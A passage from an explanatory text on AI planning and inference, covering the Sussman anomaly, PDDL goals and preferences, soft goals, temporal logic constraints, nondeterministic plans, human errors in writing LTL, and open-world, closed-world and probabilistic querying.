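| Start | 0 of 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C moved to the table | 0 of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B moved onto C, with C still on A | 1 of 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C moved to the table, then A onto B | 1 of 2 | 2 | 3 |
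| C moved to the table, then B onto C | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 |

A planner that follows the count of met conditions wrongly starts by moving B onto C. One that follows the relaxed estimate correctly moves C to the table first and then B onto C. The relaxed estimate is still too low in two rows. In the fourth row, for example, taking A off B in a relaxed plan doesn't make "A on B" false, so the plan leaves out the move that puts A back.

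A planner can find the whole solution from landmarks if it also works out their order. Every plan must clear A at some point, so the landmarks to reach are "A clear", "A on B" and "B on C". Counting them does not determine the first move, because moving C to the table and moving B onto C both leave two to reach. Hoffmann and colleagues define a *reasonable order*, which puts one fact before another if achieving them in the opposite order would mean undoing and repeating work. They show that "B on C" should come before "A on B". By the same reasoning, "A clear" should come before "B on C", since clearing A later would mean taking B off again. Achieving the landmarks in this order gives the three-move plan.

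The anomaly is less difficult than its fame suggests. Gupta and Nau showed that the right algorithm handles such interactions easily in the blocks world. Finding the shortest plan for many blocks is NP-hard, but for other reasons.

### Why one condition out of two is still failure

The number of goal conditions met is a poor measure of progress. In the table, a state that meets none of them is two moves from the goal, while another that meets half is four moves away. The number is also a poor measure of success, because under the STRIPS definition the final state must contain every goal fact. If there are two goal facts, a sequence that achieves only one is not a plan, and neither is a sequence that achieves none. If B is behind a locked door, a planner with the goal {A at desk, B at desk} reports that there is no plan, even though it could easily deliver A. A designer who would accept A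 alone has to specify that, for instance by making "B at desk" a soft goal, which a plan may leave unmet with a penalty.

It also matters whether the planner treats the parts as hints or as separate goals. Hoffmann and colleagues used landmarks as temporary goals, giving an existing planner a few at a time. This made the planner FF faster, sometimes dramatically, but usually produced slightly longer plans. Richter and Westphal found that the method could keep switching between parts of a task that interfere with each other, and that it sometimes reached a dead end in solvable problems. The planner LAMA avoids this by using landmarks only to guide a search for the complete goal.

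The same all-or-nothing standard applies when the planner is a language model. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks, including blocks-world tasks with up to 477 blocks. A separate program, VAL, checked each plan, and an invalid plan scored nothing, however close it was to being valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 planning competition, solved 234, and LAMA solved 204. GPT-3.5 had solved none. The conventional planners needed far less computing power and keep a clear advantage at finding the shortest plan.

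In blocks-world tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This strategy happens to give the three-move solution to the Sussman anomaly, but in general it wastes moves because it takes apart stacks that are already correct.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, which uses only the structure of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 245 to 231 and GPT-5's from 205 to 152. A designer should therefore not rely on names to convey meaning. A fact called "safely delivered" can represent a safe delivery only if the actions that make it true have the right preconditions.

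### Adding quantifiers, negation and numbers

Designers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A *domain file* describes the types of object, the possible facts and the actions. A *task file* lists the particular objects, the start state and the goal. The same domain file can serve every delivery in the building.

PDDL allows richer goals than a plain set of facts:

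| What the designer wants | Condition in PDDL |
|---|---|
| Every parcel is at the desk | `(forall (?p - parcel) (at ?p desk))` |
| At least one parcel is at the desk | `(exists (?p - parcel) (at ?p desk))` |
| The robot is not at the fire door | `(not (robot-at fire-door))` |
| The battery is at 20% or more | `(>= (battery) 20)` |

The first condition covers every parcel listed in the task file, but not any that somebody forgot to list. With five parcels, it amounts to five separate facts, which the planner can count as before. If the file lists no parcels, the condition is true from the start, so the empty plan satisfies it.

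The second condition is met if A is at the desk, or B is, and so on. Nilsson and Fikes allowed goals with alternatives like these in 1970. Their example was "push a box to place b", where any box would do. A planner that accepts only plain facts can handle the condition after a translation described by Keyder and Geffner. The designer adds a new fact, "some parcel delivered", and one cost-free action for each parcel, which makes the new fact true if that parcel is at the desk. The goal then contains only the new fact.

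A plain STRIPS goal can require a fact to be true but not to be false, so negation needs a similar trick. The designer can define the opposite fact, "robot not at fire door", and make every action that adds one of the two facts delete the other.

Adding numbers is a bigger extension, because a plain fact can only be true or false. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) extends the idea of ignoring delete lists to numeric variables. For the battery condition, this means ignoring the power each action uses. The estimate then does not account for the risk of running flat, so the planner may explore many routes the battery cannot support.

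Richer conditions also limit the choice of planner. LAMA accepts quantifiers and negation, but many planners support only part of PDDL. Keyder and Geffner tested planners on six sets of competition problems. Three of the sets used numbers in the preconditions of actions, and the version of Gamer they needed could not run on those three. The HSP* family of planners had a bug that could produce invalid plans when a number could both rise and fall. A designer who uses numeric conditions should check the plan with an independent tool such as VAL.

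All four conditions in the table apply to the plan's final state. "Never cross the wet patch" is a temporal goal, a condition on the whole trajectory, and expressing it requires a further extension of the language.

### A goal without a reason

A list of goal conditions, however detailed, does not include the reason anyone wants them met. Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, argues that this reason is the most important part of a problem. The usual description consists of a start state, a goal and a model of the actions. It omits what is wrong with the start state and why the goal would fix it, so people have to supply every problem and the agent cannot explain its purpose.

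Cox compares two block-stacking tasks. In the first, the planner has to put block A on block B, for no particular reason. In the second, the blocks form a house, and the planner has to put a triangular block on top to keep the rain out. A classical planner treats both as the same kind of task. Cox calls the first a puzzle and reserves the word "problem" for a situation that threatens to limit an agent's choice of goals or actions.

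Researchers in *goal reasoning* want agents to manage their own goals. In Cox's proposal, the agent receives its current state, the state it expected, its background knowledge and a record of what it has done. It has to recognise that something is wrong, explain the cause, and form a goal that would remove that cause. It outputs the explanation, the new goal and a plan. Cox illustrates the approach with MIDCA, a software agent that controls a simulated underwater vehicle clearing mines from a shipping lane.

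The objection matters little for a routine errand, since the robot can deliver a parcel without being given the reason. It matters more when circumstances change. Suppose parcel A has to be at the desk because a courier will collect it at five. A classical planner can look for another route if the door on the dry route is locked, but it will still plan the delivery if the courier has already left, because the goal doesn't mention the courier. The designer could fix this case within PDDL by changing the goal from "A at desk" to "courier has A", but would then have to include the courier in the model.

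Goal reasoning is meant to cover cases that the designer did not foresee, but somebody still has to define what counts as a problem. Cox defines it broadly. In one example, a homeowner's neighbours leave their lawns uncut, which lowers the value of the house. Cox counts this as a problem even if the owner does not want to sell, because it limits what the owner could do later. An agent that used this definition might form many goals that nobody had asked for. Cox also acknowledges that it is difficult to separate true problems from minor discrepancies, and that existing systems cannot fully make the inferences the proposal requires.

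## Adding preferences and conditions on the route

A classical planning goal doesn't rank partial successes when the robot can't achieve every condition, and it doesn't limit how the robot reaches the goal. Designers often care about both. Planning researchers rank partial successes by assigning a numerical value to each condition, and they limit the route by writing conditions on the whole trajectory.

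### Soft goals and net benefit

A *soft goal* is a condition with a utility, a positive number that a plan earns if the condition holds at the end. The *net benefit* of a plan is the total utility it earns minus the cost of its actions. Keyder and Geffner write this for a plan π with cost c(π) as

u(π) = Σ u(p) − c(π)

where the sum runs over the soft goals p that hold in the final state. The best plan is the one with the highest net benefit.

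Suppose delivering parcel A is worth 20 points and parcel B 8, each move subtracts 1, and the robot keeps to the dry route. Delivering A alone takes 10 moves and earns 20 − 10 = 10 points. Delivering both takes 22 moves and earns 28 − 22 = 6, and staying in the hall earns 0. The robot should therefore deliver A and leave B in the side room. Fetching B adds 12 moves, so it is worthwhile only if B is worth more than 12 points.

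That threshold is useful because few people know what a parcel is worth in points. A designer can more easily decide whether to send the robot on a 12-move detour for B.

A planning problem can combine soft goals with ordinary "hard" ones. If delivering A is a hard goal, the robot must do it whatever the plan's cost, and only delivering B is optional. If every goal is soft, the best plan never has a negative net benefit, because the empty plan has zero cost. A robot that doesn't move may therefore be planning correctly with utilities that are too low. For example, if A is worth 9 points and B is worth 8, the best plan is to stay in the hall.

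The formula adds utilities, which is wrong when one parcel's value depends on the other. Say A is a laptop and B is its charger, which is useless alone. The designer should then attach the 8 points to the combined condition "A at desk and B at desk". Keyder and Geffner show how to handle both such combinations and penalties. A penalty of 10 for finishing in front of the fire door is equivalent to a utility of 10 for finishing anywhere else, because every plan's score differs by 10 points between the two versions.

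### Turning soft goals into ordinary costs

Keyder and Geffner translate any problem with soft goals into one with only hard goals and action costs. This proves that soft goals don't require a new kind of planner that chooses which conditions to achieve as well as how to achieve them.

For each soft goal p, the translation adds a hard goal p′, which the planner can achieve in two ways. The action *collect(p)* has zero cost but requires p to be true. The action *forgo(p)* requires p to be false and has a cost equal to the value of p. The translation also adds a zero-cost action, *end*, which disables all the original actions and makes collecting and forgoing possible. Without *end*, the robot could put B on the desk, collect, and then carry B away.

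Each plan now pays for its moves and for whatever it gives up:

| Plan | Moves | Paid for forgoing | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver A | 10 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Deliver A and B | 22 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 28 | 28 | 0 |

In every row, the total cost is 28 minus the net benefit. The 28 is the sum of all the utilities, which is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest total cost in the translated problem has the highest net benefit in the original one.

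Keyder and Geffner tested the translation on problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. Among planners that guarantee the best plan, the strongest one built for soft goals, Gamer, had solved 71 of 180 problems. A version of HSP* with no support for soft goals solved 78 of the translated problems. Among planners without that guarantee, LAMA used the translated problems and found the best plan or tied for it in 97 of 110 cases by their table, or 98 by their text. The best planner built for soft goals did so in 34.

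Part of the gap arose because the competing planners were weak. The HSP* version built for soft goals solved only 49 problems, and it worked by finding an optimal plan for roughly every possible subset of the soft goals. In an earlier experiment by Benton, Do and Kambhampati, a soft-goal planner had beaten an ordinary one on translated problems. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result partly to the ordinary planner's heuristic, which was so uninformative that it led to plans that forwent every soft goal. They also point out that the earlier translation didn't fix the order of the collect and forgo actions at the end of a plan, as theirs does. Ten such actions can be arranged in 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent orders. The translation is a good default, but a designer who gets a plan that forgoes every soft goal has reason to suspect the planner as well as the utilities.

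### When value and cost have different units

Calculating net benefit requires utilities and costs to be in the same unit. Often they aren't, as when the cost is battery charge and the utility is a colleague's convenience. *Oversubscription planning* avoids the comparison by setting a budget for cost and having the planner maximise utility within it.

The two approaches can favor different plans given the same numbers. With a battery that lasts 22 moves, the best oversubscription plan delivers both parcels, because 28 points is more than 20 and unused charge adds no points. The best net-benefit plan still delivers only A. If the battery lasts only 15 moves, the best plan under both approaches is to deliver only A.

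*In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, by Katz and Mirkis, shows that a budget can also make the problem harder. Maximising net benefit and maximising value under a budget are both PSPACE-complete in general. But suppose the robot has a list of errands that don't affect one another. To maximise net benefit, it can judge each errand separately and do those worth more than the moves they take. Under a budget, doing one errand can leave too few moves for another. Suppose the robot has 10 moves, one errand worth 7 points that takes 6 moves, and two errands worth 5 points that take 5 moves each. The first errand gives the most points per move, but doing it leaves only 4 moves, too few for either of the others, so the total is 7 points instead of 10. Choosing the best set of errands is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, although standard methods solve it quickly when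 the budget is a small whole number.

### Linear temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is the most common language for conditions on the whole trajectory, such as staying dry along the way. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not".

LTL originally described systems that run forever, such as operating systems, and its formulas apply to infinite sequences of states. Plans are finite, so planners usually need the finite-trace version, LTLf. The table gives the LTLf operators, evaluated at position i of a trajectory with states s₀ to s_N.

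| Operator | Symbol | True at position i if |
|---|---|---|
| always x | G x | x holds at every position from i to N |
| eventually x | F x | x holds at some position from i to N |
| next x | X x | position i + 1 exists, and x holds there |
| x until y | x U y | y holds at some position j from i to N, and x holds at every position from i up to but not including j |

The end of the trajectory can act as a deadline. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who may want ice cream and has to eat it before it melts. If the trajectory ends when the ice cream melts, the formula is G(wants → F eats). In ordinary LTL, the designer also has to add a fact for "melted" and require that the ice cream eventually melts, that it stays melted, and that the eating happens before it melts.

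The end of a trajectory also causes trouble for "next". The formula G X dry requires every state to have a dry successor. Under LTLf, no finite trajectory satisfies it, because the last state has no successor. LTLf therefore also offers a *weak next*, which is true when there is no next state. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, by Bauer and Haslum, examines another common convention, which keeps ordinary LTL and treats the last state as repeating forever. A robot that stays dry from its first move onwards then satisfies G X dry. A designer who uses "next" should find out which convention the planner follows.

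These operators make it easy to distinguish two kinds of goal. An *achievement goal* requires the agent to make a condition true, such as "A is at the desk". A *maintenance goal* requires it to keep a condition true throughout, such as "the robot is off the wet patch". Most errands need both, as in F(A at desk) ∧ G(¬wet), because an achievement goal alone does not restrict the route, and the robot can often satisfy a maintenance goal alone by doing nothing, such as staying in the hall to avoid the wet patch.

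"Eventually A at desk" is still true if the robot puts A on the desk and then takes it away. The obvious fix is F G(A at desk), "eventually always". On a finite trajectory, this holds exactly when A is at the desk in the last state, so it is equivalent to the classical goal. Neither version constrains what happens to the parcel after the plan ends.

### Writing route conditions in PDDL3

PDDL3, an extension of the planning language PDDL, has a fixed set of temporal operators. Gerevini and Long designed it for the fifth International Planning Competition, which put more emphasis on plan quality (*Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, 2005). They kept the set small and didn't allow temporal operators to be nested, so that competitors could adapt their planners in time. In the table, φ and ψ are ordinary conditions on a single state.

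| Operator | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `(at end φ)` | φ holds in the last state; this is the default for a plain goal |
| `(always φ)` | φ holds in every state |
| `(sometime φ)` | φ holds in at least one state |
| `(within t φ)` | φ holds in some state no later than time t |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch |
| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later |
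| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | whenever φ holds, ψ has held in an earlier state |
| `(always-within t φ ψ)` | whenever φ holds, ψ holds within the next t time units |

Two more operators, `hold-during` and `hold-after`, require a condition to hold over a particular period. Gerevini and Long left out a "next" operator because several actions in a plan can overlap, so the next change of state might be something irrelevant in another part of the building.

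The parcel robot's route has three conditions. It must never step on the wet patch. It must sign in at security before it enters the side room. Whenever its battery falls below 20%, it must reach the charger within 10 steps.

```
(always (not (robot-at wet-patch)))
(sometime-before (robot-at side-room) (robot-at security))
(always-within 10 (< (battery) 20) (robot-at charger))
```

The first condition rules out the short route, and the state doesn't need the extra record that a goal test would require. This condition also applies to the start state, so a robot that starts on the wet patch has no valid plan.

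The second is easy to write backwards, because its second argument is the event that must come first. It also doesn't require the robot to visit security, because a robot that never enters the side room satisfies it automatically.

Under the third condition, if the battery drops to 19% one step before the desk, the robot can't just deliver the parcel and stop, because it must visit the charger before the plan ends. A designer who finds this too strict could relax the condition for a robot that is already at the desk.

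Some natural conditions are not among the available types. For example, "Whenever the robot reaches the charger, it must stay there until the battery is full" combines "always" with "until". Gerevini and Long mention such conditions as a possible extension.

### Preferences over routes, and what a violation costs

PDDL3 can make any of these conditions soft. The designer gives the condition a name and then uses the name in a formula, called the metric, that the planner minimises:

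```
(preference dry (always (not (robot-at wet-patch))))
(:metric minimize (+ (total-time) (* 10 (is-violated dry))))
```

A plan that crosses the wet patch is now valid but has a penalty of 10. If each move takes one unit of time, the short route totals 6 + 10 = 16 and the dry route totals 10.

The term `is-violated` records whether a preference failed, but not by how much. A robot gets the same penalty of 10 whether it steps on the wet patch once or many times, so after the first wet step the planner has no reason to avoid a second one.

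Designers can partly work around this by splitting one preference into several. Gerevini and Long give the example of tourists who should all visit Paris. A single preference covering every tourist is violated once, whether one person misses Paris or fifty do. With a separate preference for each tourist, the number of violations is the number of people who missed Paris. The two versions differ only in whether the word `preference` comes before or after `forall`. Designers can also attach a preference to an action's precondition, because PDDL3 counts a violation each time a plan uses the action without satisfying that preference. If "the floor is dry" is a preferred precondition of moving, each move across a wet floor counts as another violation.

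Other languages measure the degree to which a trajectory satisfies a formula. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is related to LTL and handles quantities that vary over time, such as speed or charge. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) gives the definition of its *robustness*, a number that is positive when a trajectory satisfies a formula. For "the battery is at 20% or more", the robustness is the charge minus 20, so a charge of 35% gives +15 and a charge of 12% gives −8. For "the battery is always at 20% or more", it is the lowest of these values along the trajectory. A planner can use robustness to compare how bad two failures are, but because only the lowest value counts, a brief dip to 12% scores the same as an hour at 12%.

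The weights in a metric can also lead a planner to ignore the preferences they are meant to express. In another of Gerevini and Long's examples, someone has three jobs to finish. The planner minimizes a metric that adds 5 per hour of work, 4 for missing the coffee break that everyone else takes, 2 for taking no break at all and 1 for leaving a paper unreviewed. A 4-hour plan that satisfies none of the three preferences scores 20 + 7 = 27. A 6-hour plan with a break taken alone and a finished review scores 34, and an 8-hour plan that satisfies everything scores 40. Violating all three preferences adds only 7, less than an hour and a half of work does, so the planner will never choose a plan that takes two hours longer to satisfy them.

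Sometimes a designer wants a preference to outrank time, however long the detour. A large weight may not be enough, because the longest possible detour may be unknown. Gerevini and Long suggest adding 1 − 1/(total time) to the violation count. For any plan that takes at least one unit of time, this term lies between 0 and 1, so it only affects the choice between plans with the same number of violations. The dry route then scores 0.90, where lower is better, the 22-move detour 0.95, and the short wet route 1.83.

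### Plans for actions that can fail

Route conditions become harder to guarantee when a robot's actions have uncertain outcomes. In *fully observable nondeterministic planning*, the designer lists the possible outcomes of each action without giving their probabilities, and the agent sees which one occurred. The solver returns a policy, whose choices may depend on everything that has happened so far. Planning researchers distinguish three levels of guarantee.

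A *weak* solution reaches the goal in at least one possible run. The short route is only a weak solution, because the robot may stay upright and reach the goal, but a fall loses the parcel for good.

A *strong* solution reaches the goal in every possible run. The dry route is strong if every move on it works as intended.

A *strong cyclic* solution may have to repeat some steps, but it reaches the goal as long as the same failures don't repeat forever. For example, if the robot's gripper sometimes slips and leaves parcel B where it was, trying again until the pickup succeeds is a strong cyclic solution. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) defines it as a policy for which every *fair* run ends with the goal satisfied. Roughly, a run is fair if any outcome that gets endless chances to happen eventually does.

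The designer has to decide whether the fairness assumption is realistic. A policy of retrying may well lift a slippery parcel on the third try, but if the gripper is broken, the same policy keeps the robot in the side room until its battery dies. Since the model contains no probabilities, it represents a gripper that slips once in a thousand tries the same way as one that slips 999 times.

### What temporal goals cost the planner

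When every action has one known outcome, adding an LTLf goal doesn't raise the worst-case difficulty of planning, which De Giacomo and colleagues note is PSPACE-complete either way. When actions can fail, the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. An exponential such as 2⁵ is 32, while the double exponential, 2 to the power of 2⁵, is about 4.3 billion.

The difficulty arises because the formula refers to future states, so partway through a trajectory the solver has to keep track of every way in which the rest could still satisfy it. *Pure-past* temporal logic avoids this by evaluating the formula at the final state and looking back. Its basic operators are "yesterday" (in the previous state) and "since", which are used to define "once" (at some point so far) and "historically" (at every point so far). With pure-past goals, the worst case drops to a single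 exponential.

De Giacomo and colleagues use this to turn a pure-past goal into an ordinary planning goal. For the goal "A is at the desk, and historically the robot has been off the wet patch", the translation adds one fact to the state, "the robot was on the wet patch before now", which starts out false. After each action, it becomes true if it was already true or if the robot has just left the wet patch. The new goal is that A is at the desk, the robot isn't on the wet patch, and the added fact is false. The number of added facts grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, and existing planners can solve the result. A similar memory lets designers turn temporal formulas into rewards, which otherwise can't depend on anything before the latest step.

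Pure-past logic can express everything that LTLf can, but the best known methods for converting between them can take triply exponential time. A designer therefore gets the benefit of pure-past logic only by writing the goal in the past tense from the start. Many route conditions suit this form well. For example, "Sign in at security before entering the side room" becomes "historically, if the robot was in the side room, it had once been at security before that".

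### Preferences without a complete ranking

Utilities and violation weights rank every pair of plans, even when the designer has no view about some of them. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) gives two reasons why a ranking might be incomplete. The agent may have to act before it has learned all the user's preferences, for instance because it has lost contact with a server. Or the outcomes may have no common standard for comparison, like the quality of an apple and that of a banana.

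Their example is a bee robot that pollinates Bob's garden on a limited battery. Tulips have the shortest life, so Bob most wants the robot to pollinate them first and then at least one other kind of flower. The worst outcome is that it pollinates no tulips and at most one other kind. The two outcomes in between are that it pollinates only the tulips, or that it pollinates two kinds but doesn't start with tulips. Bob has no preference between these two.

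Treating the two middle outcomes as incomparable is different from giving them equal utility. If they were equal, even the smallest bonus, such as one extra orchid, would decide the choice, whereas a small bonus may not decide it if they are incomparable.

The weather and a bird can interfere, so each policy can lead to several different outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues prefer one policy to another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or a better one, and for at least one outcome it is more likely to. Suppose three policies each achieve Bob's favourite outcome half the time. In the other half, the first produces "only tulips", the second "two kinds, tulips not first", and the third the worst outcome. The first two both beat the third, but neither beats the other. The solver looks for policies that no other policy beats, and if it finds several, someone still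 has to choose among them.

A ranking without numbers also doesn't settle which risks are worth taking, even when Bob can compare the outcomes. Suppose one policy is certain to pollinate only the tulips, and another has a 1% chance of the best outcome and a 99% chance of the worst. Most gardeners would take the first, but by this rule neither policy beats the other, because the second is more likely to produce the best outcome. To exclude such gambles, Bob would have to state how much better one outcome is than another, which means assigning utilities after all.

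### How often people misread temporal formulas

A planner will follow a formula even if it is wrong, so the designer has to understand what they have written. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) began studying how well people understand LTL after neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in a roboticist's introductory talk on it. They asked people to translate short English sentences into LTL and short formulas into English. A later study asked other groups similar questions and also covered LTLf.

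| Respondents | Study | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when describing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 2022 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 2022 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 2022 | 47% | 24% |
| 40 students on a course about autonomous agents | Later | 21–25% | 16% |
| 24 respondents from an LTLf research symposium | Later | 34% | 20% |
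| 31 beginners on an embedded-systems course | Later | 66% | 48% |

The questions differed between groups, so small gaps between the rows mean little, and some symposium respondents were under time pressure. But in every group, people made more mistakes when writing formulas, which designers have to do, than when reading them.

The most common writing error in the 2022 study was a missing "always". Suppose a robot must stay still for good once an alarm has sounded. The correct formula is G(alarm → G still). Without the inner G, the robot may move again as soon as the alarm stops. In the later study, 14 people made a different error when specifying that a light should be on in exactly one state. They wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which means "at some point the light is on, and after that it is always off". This formula also allows the light to be on earlier.

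People misunderstand "until" in two ways. In the 2022 study, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud believed that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened. Other people believed that x must stop once y happens. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this second error with the sentence "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". In English, this suggests that the motor then switches off, but the formula "on U destination" allows it to keep running. A designer who wants it off has to write "on U (destination ∧ ¬on)".

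Checking a finished specification is also difficult. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people STL specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, they asked whether every plan that met the specification would win the game (making it valid), whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it at all. The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did lean towards that answer. They were right more often than not about the valid specifications, but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they had found one winning plan.

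Putting the formulas into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. The 13 people who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The task was new to everybody, and a mistake lost them only a small bonus, so the result may not apply to engineers checking their own robots. Still, it is evidence against the common assumption that writing a specification in logic makes it easy to check. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, and none had tested them on people other than their authors.

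People seem to do better at judging single trajectories. In the later study by Greenman and colleagues, the beginners who got 66% of the writing questions wrong made mistakes on only 27% of those that asked whether a given trajectory satisfied a formula. Prasad and colleagues' method relies on this kind of judgement. It starts with several candidate formulas for the same English sentence and finds trajectories that satisfy one candidate but not another. It then asks a person which of these trajectories fit the sentence, so the person never has to read a formula. In a trial, people who knew essentially no LTL had to classify a median of 8 trajectories when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine.

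## Asking a question: truth, ignorance and probability

An *inference engine* answers a query using a *knowledge base* of stored facts and rules. The designer has to decide what makes an answer correct, including when the stored facts don't settle the question.

### Tell and ask

Levesque's *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) defines a knowledge base by what people can do with it, which is to *tell* it facts and *ask* it questions. How the program stores the facts doesn't matter, so a table and a list of formulas count as the same knowledge base if they give the same answers to every question. Poole and Mackworth, in *Designing Agents*, call this level of description the *knowledge level*. It covers an agent's knowledge and goals, but not how it reasons.

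On this view, an answer is correct if what people have put in the knowledge base *entails* it. A knowledge base K entails a sentence q, written K ⊨ q, if q is true in every possible world in which everything in K is true.

Suppose parcel B must be in the kitchen, the side room or the van, and someone tells the knowledge base that it is not in the van. Two possible worlds remain. "B is in the building" is true in both, so the answer is yes, and "B is in the van" is false in both, so the answer is no. "B is in the kitchen" is true in one and false in the other. The knowledge base entails neither this sentence nor its negation, so the correct answer is "unknown".

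If the person was wrong and B is still in the van, "yes" remains the correct answer to "Is B in the building?", even though it is false. A designer who wants true answers also has to control what people tell the system.

Levesque's questions can be about what the knowledge base knows as well as about the world. If the knowledge base records that B is in some room but not which one, the answer to "Is B in some room?" is yes, and the answer to "Is there a room that the knowledge base knows B is in?" is no. A robot that has to fetch B needs a yes to the second question. Levesque showed that a system that handles such questions can still store its knowledge in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not".

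### When a fact is missing

Suppose the office's delivery log lists parcels A and C, and someone asks whether B has arrived. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing fact may be true or false, so the answer is "unknown". Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything the knowledge base doesn't entail is false, so the answer is "no". The start state of a STRIPS problem uses the closed-world assumption.

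The right choice depends on how complete the records are. If a scanner at the desk logs every parcel, a missing entry is good evidence that B hasn't arrived. But if a patient's record lists no penicillin allergy because nobody asked, answering "no" is dangerous.

A designer can also close the world for some facts and leave it open for others. Golden's *Leap Before You Look* describes a planner for a software agent that works with Unix commands. After the agent lists the files in a folder, it knows that any file missing from the list is not in that folder, but it has learned nothing about other folders.

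In a closed world, adding facts to the knowledge base can turn a "no" into a "yes". This never happens in an open world, where new facts can turn "unknown" into "yes" or "no". If a clerk logs parcel B an hour late, for example, the closed-world answer changes from "no" to "yes", and a program that acted on the "no" may already have ordered a replacement.

The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions from statements containing "or". Suppose a knowledge base contains only the statement that B is in the kitchen or the side room. It doesn't entail that B is in the kitchen, so under the assumption it is false that B is in the kitchen. By the same reasoning, it is false that B is in the side room. Together, these conclusions contradict the original statement.

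### Contradictions

In classical logic, a knowledge base that contains a contradiction entails every sentence. Suppose the clerk adds to it that parcel A is at the desk, and the camera software adds that A is not at the desk. No possible world makes both statements true, so no world fits the knowledge base and makes any given sentence false. Every sentence is therefore entailed.

If a knowledge base contains both "A is at the desk" and "A is not at the desk", an inference engine can prove in two steps that the fire door is open, and can prove in the same way that it is closed. To prove that it is open, the engine first infers "A is at the desk or the fire door is open" from the first statement. Since the second statement rules out A being at the desk, the engine then concludes that the fire door is open.

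One simple check for inconsistency is to ask some questions together with their negations. If the system answers yes to both "Is the fire door open?" and "Is the fire door not open?", its knowledge base is inconsistent. Passing the check on a few questions doesn't prove consistency, since an inference engine with limited time may miss a contradiction.

The designer can often avoid the problem by storing who said what. "The clerk said that A is at the desk" and "the camera software reported that A is not at the desk" can both be true. The system then needs probabilities to work out which source is more likely to be right.

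### Answering with a probability

A logical query gets the same "unknown" whether parcel A is almost certainly at the desk or almost certainly lost. A *probabilistic query* returns the probability of a statement q given the evidence e:

P(q | e) = P(q and e) / P(e)

Suppose the question is "Did parcel A arrive?" and 90% of parcels arrive. The *prior*, the probability before any evidence, is then 0.9. A camera above the desk reports a parcel with probability 0.95 if one is there and with probability 0.2 if the desk is empty, perhaps because of a shadow. The camera now reports a parcel.

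The probability that the parcel is there and the camera reports it is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The probability that the desk is empty and the camera reports a parcel is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total probability of the report is therefore 0.875, and the updated probability that A arrived, called the *posterior*, is 0.855 / 0.875, or about 0.977. If the camera had reported an empty desk, the posterior would have been 0.045 / 0.125 = 0.36.

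The answer depends on the prior as well as the camera's accuracy. If only half of all parcels arrived, the same report would give a probability of 0.826. The answer also depends on whether the designer assumes that errors are independent. If they are, a second report raises the probability from 0.977 to 0.995, but a shadow that caused one mistake will probably cause the same mistake a second later. A designer who counts such reports as separate evidence will be far too confident in the answers.

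A designer can ask for the most probable value of one fact, or for the *most probable explanation*, which is the single most likely account of everything at once. These can disagree. Say the robot has gone out again, and the evidence leaves three possible accounts:

| Route | Did A arrive? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | No | 0.4 |
| Wet | Yes | 0.3 |
| Dry | Yes | 0.3 |

The most probable explanation is that the robot took the wet route and lost parcel A. But the probability that A arrived is 0.6, because it arrives in two of the other explanations and their probabilities add up to 0.6. Someone who only wants to know about the parcel should ask just whether it arrived.

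Choosing the most probable answer to each question separately can produce an impossible combination. Suppose exactly one of three parcels is missing, and each is equally likely to be the missing one. Each parcel is then present with probability 2/3, so the best separate answer for each is "present", but the probability that all three are present is zero. Someone who needs a consistent account, such as a mechanic deciding which set of parts to replace, should ask for the full explanation instead of separate answers.

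### Grading the answers

When a query has many answers, the designer has to decide whether missing answers are worse than wrong ones. *Designing Agents* gives the example of a user who asks for all the information about resorts that may have unsanitary food practices. An agent with incomplete knowledge can guarantee that nothing is missing only by returning everything about every resort, which is useless. A *false positive* is a harmless resort on the list, and a *false negative* is an unsanitary one left off. A traveller with a weak stomach would accept many false positives to avoid one false negative.

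An answer of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong, so probabilities have to be graded differently. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An answer of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the parcel arrived and 0.49 if it didn't.

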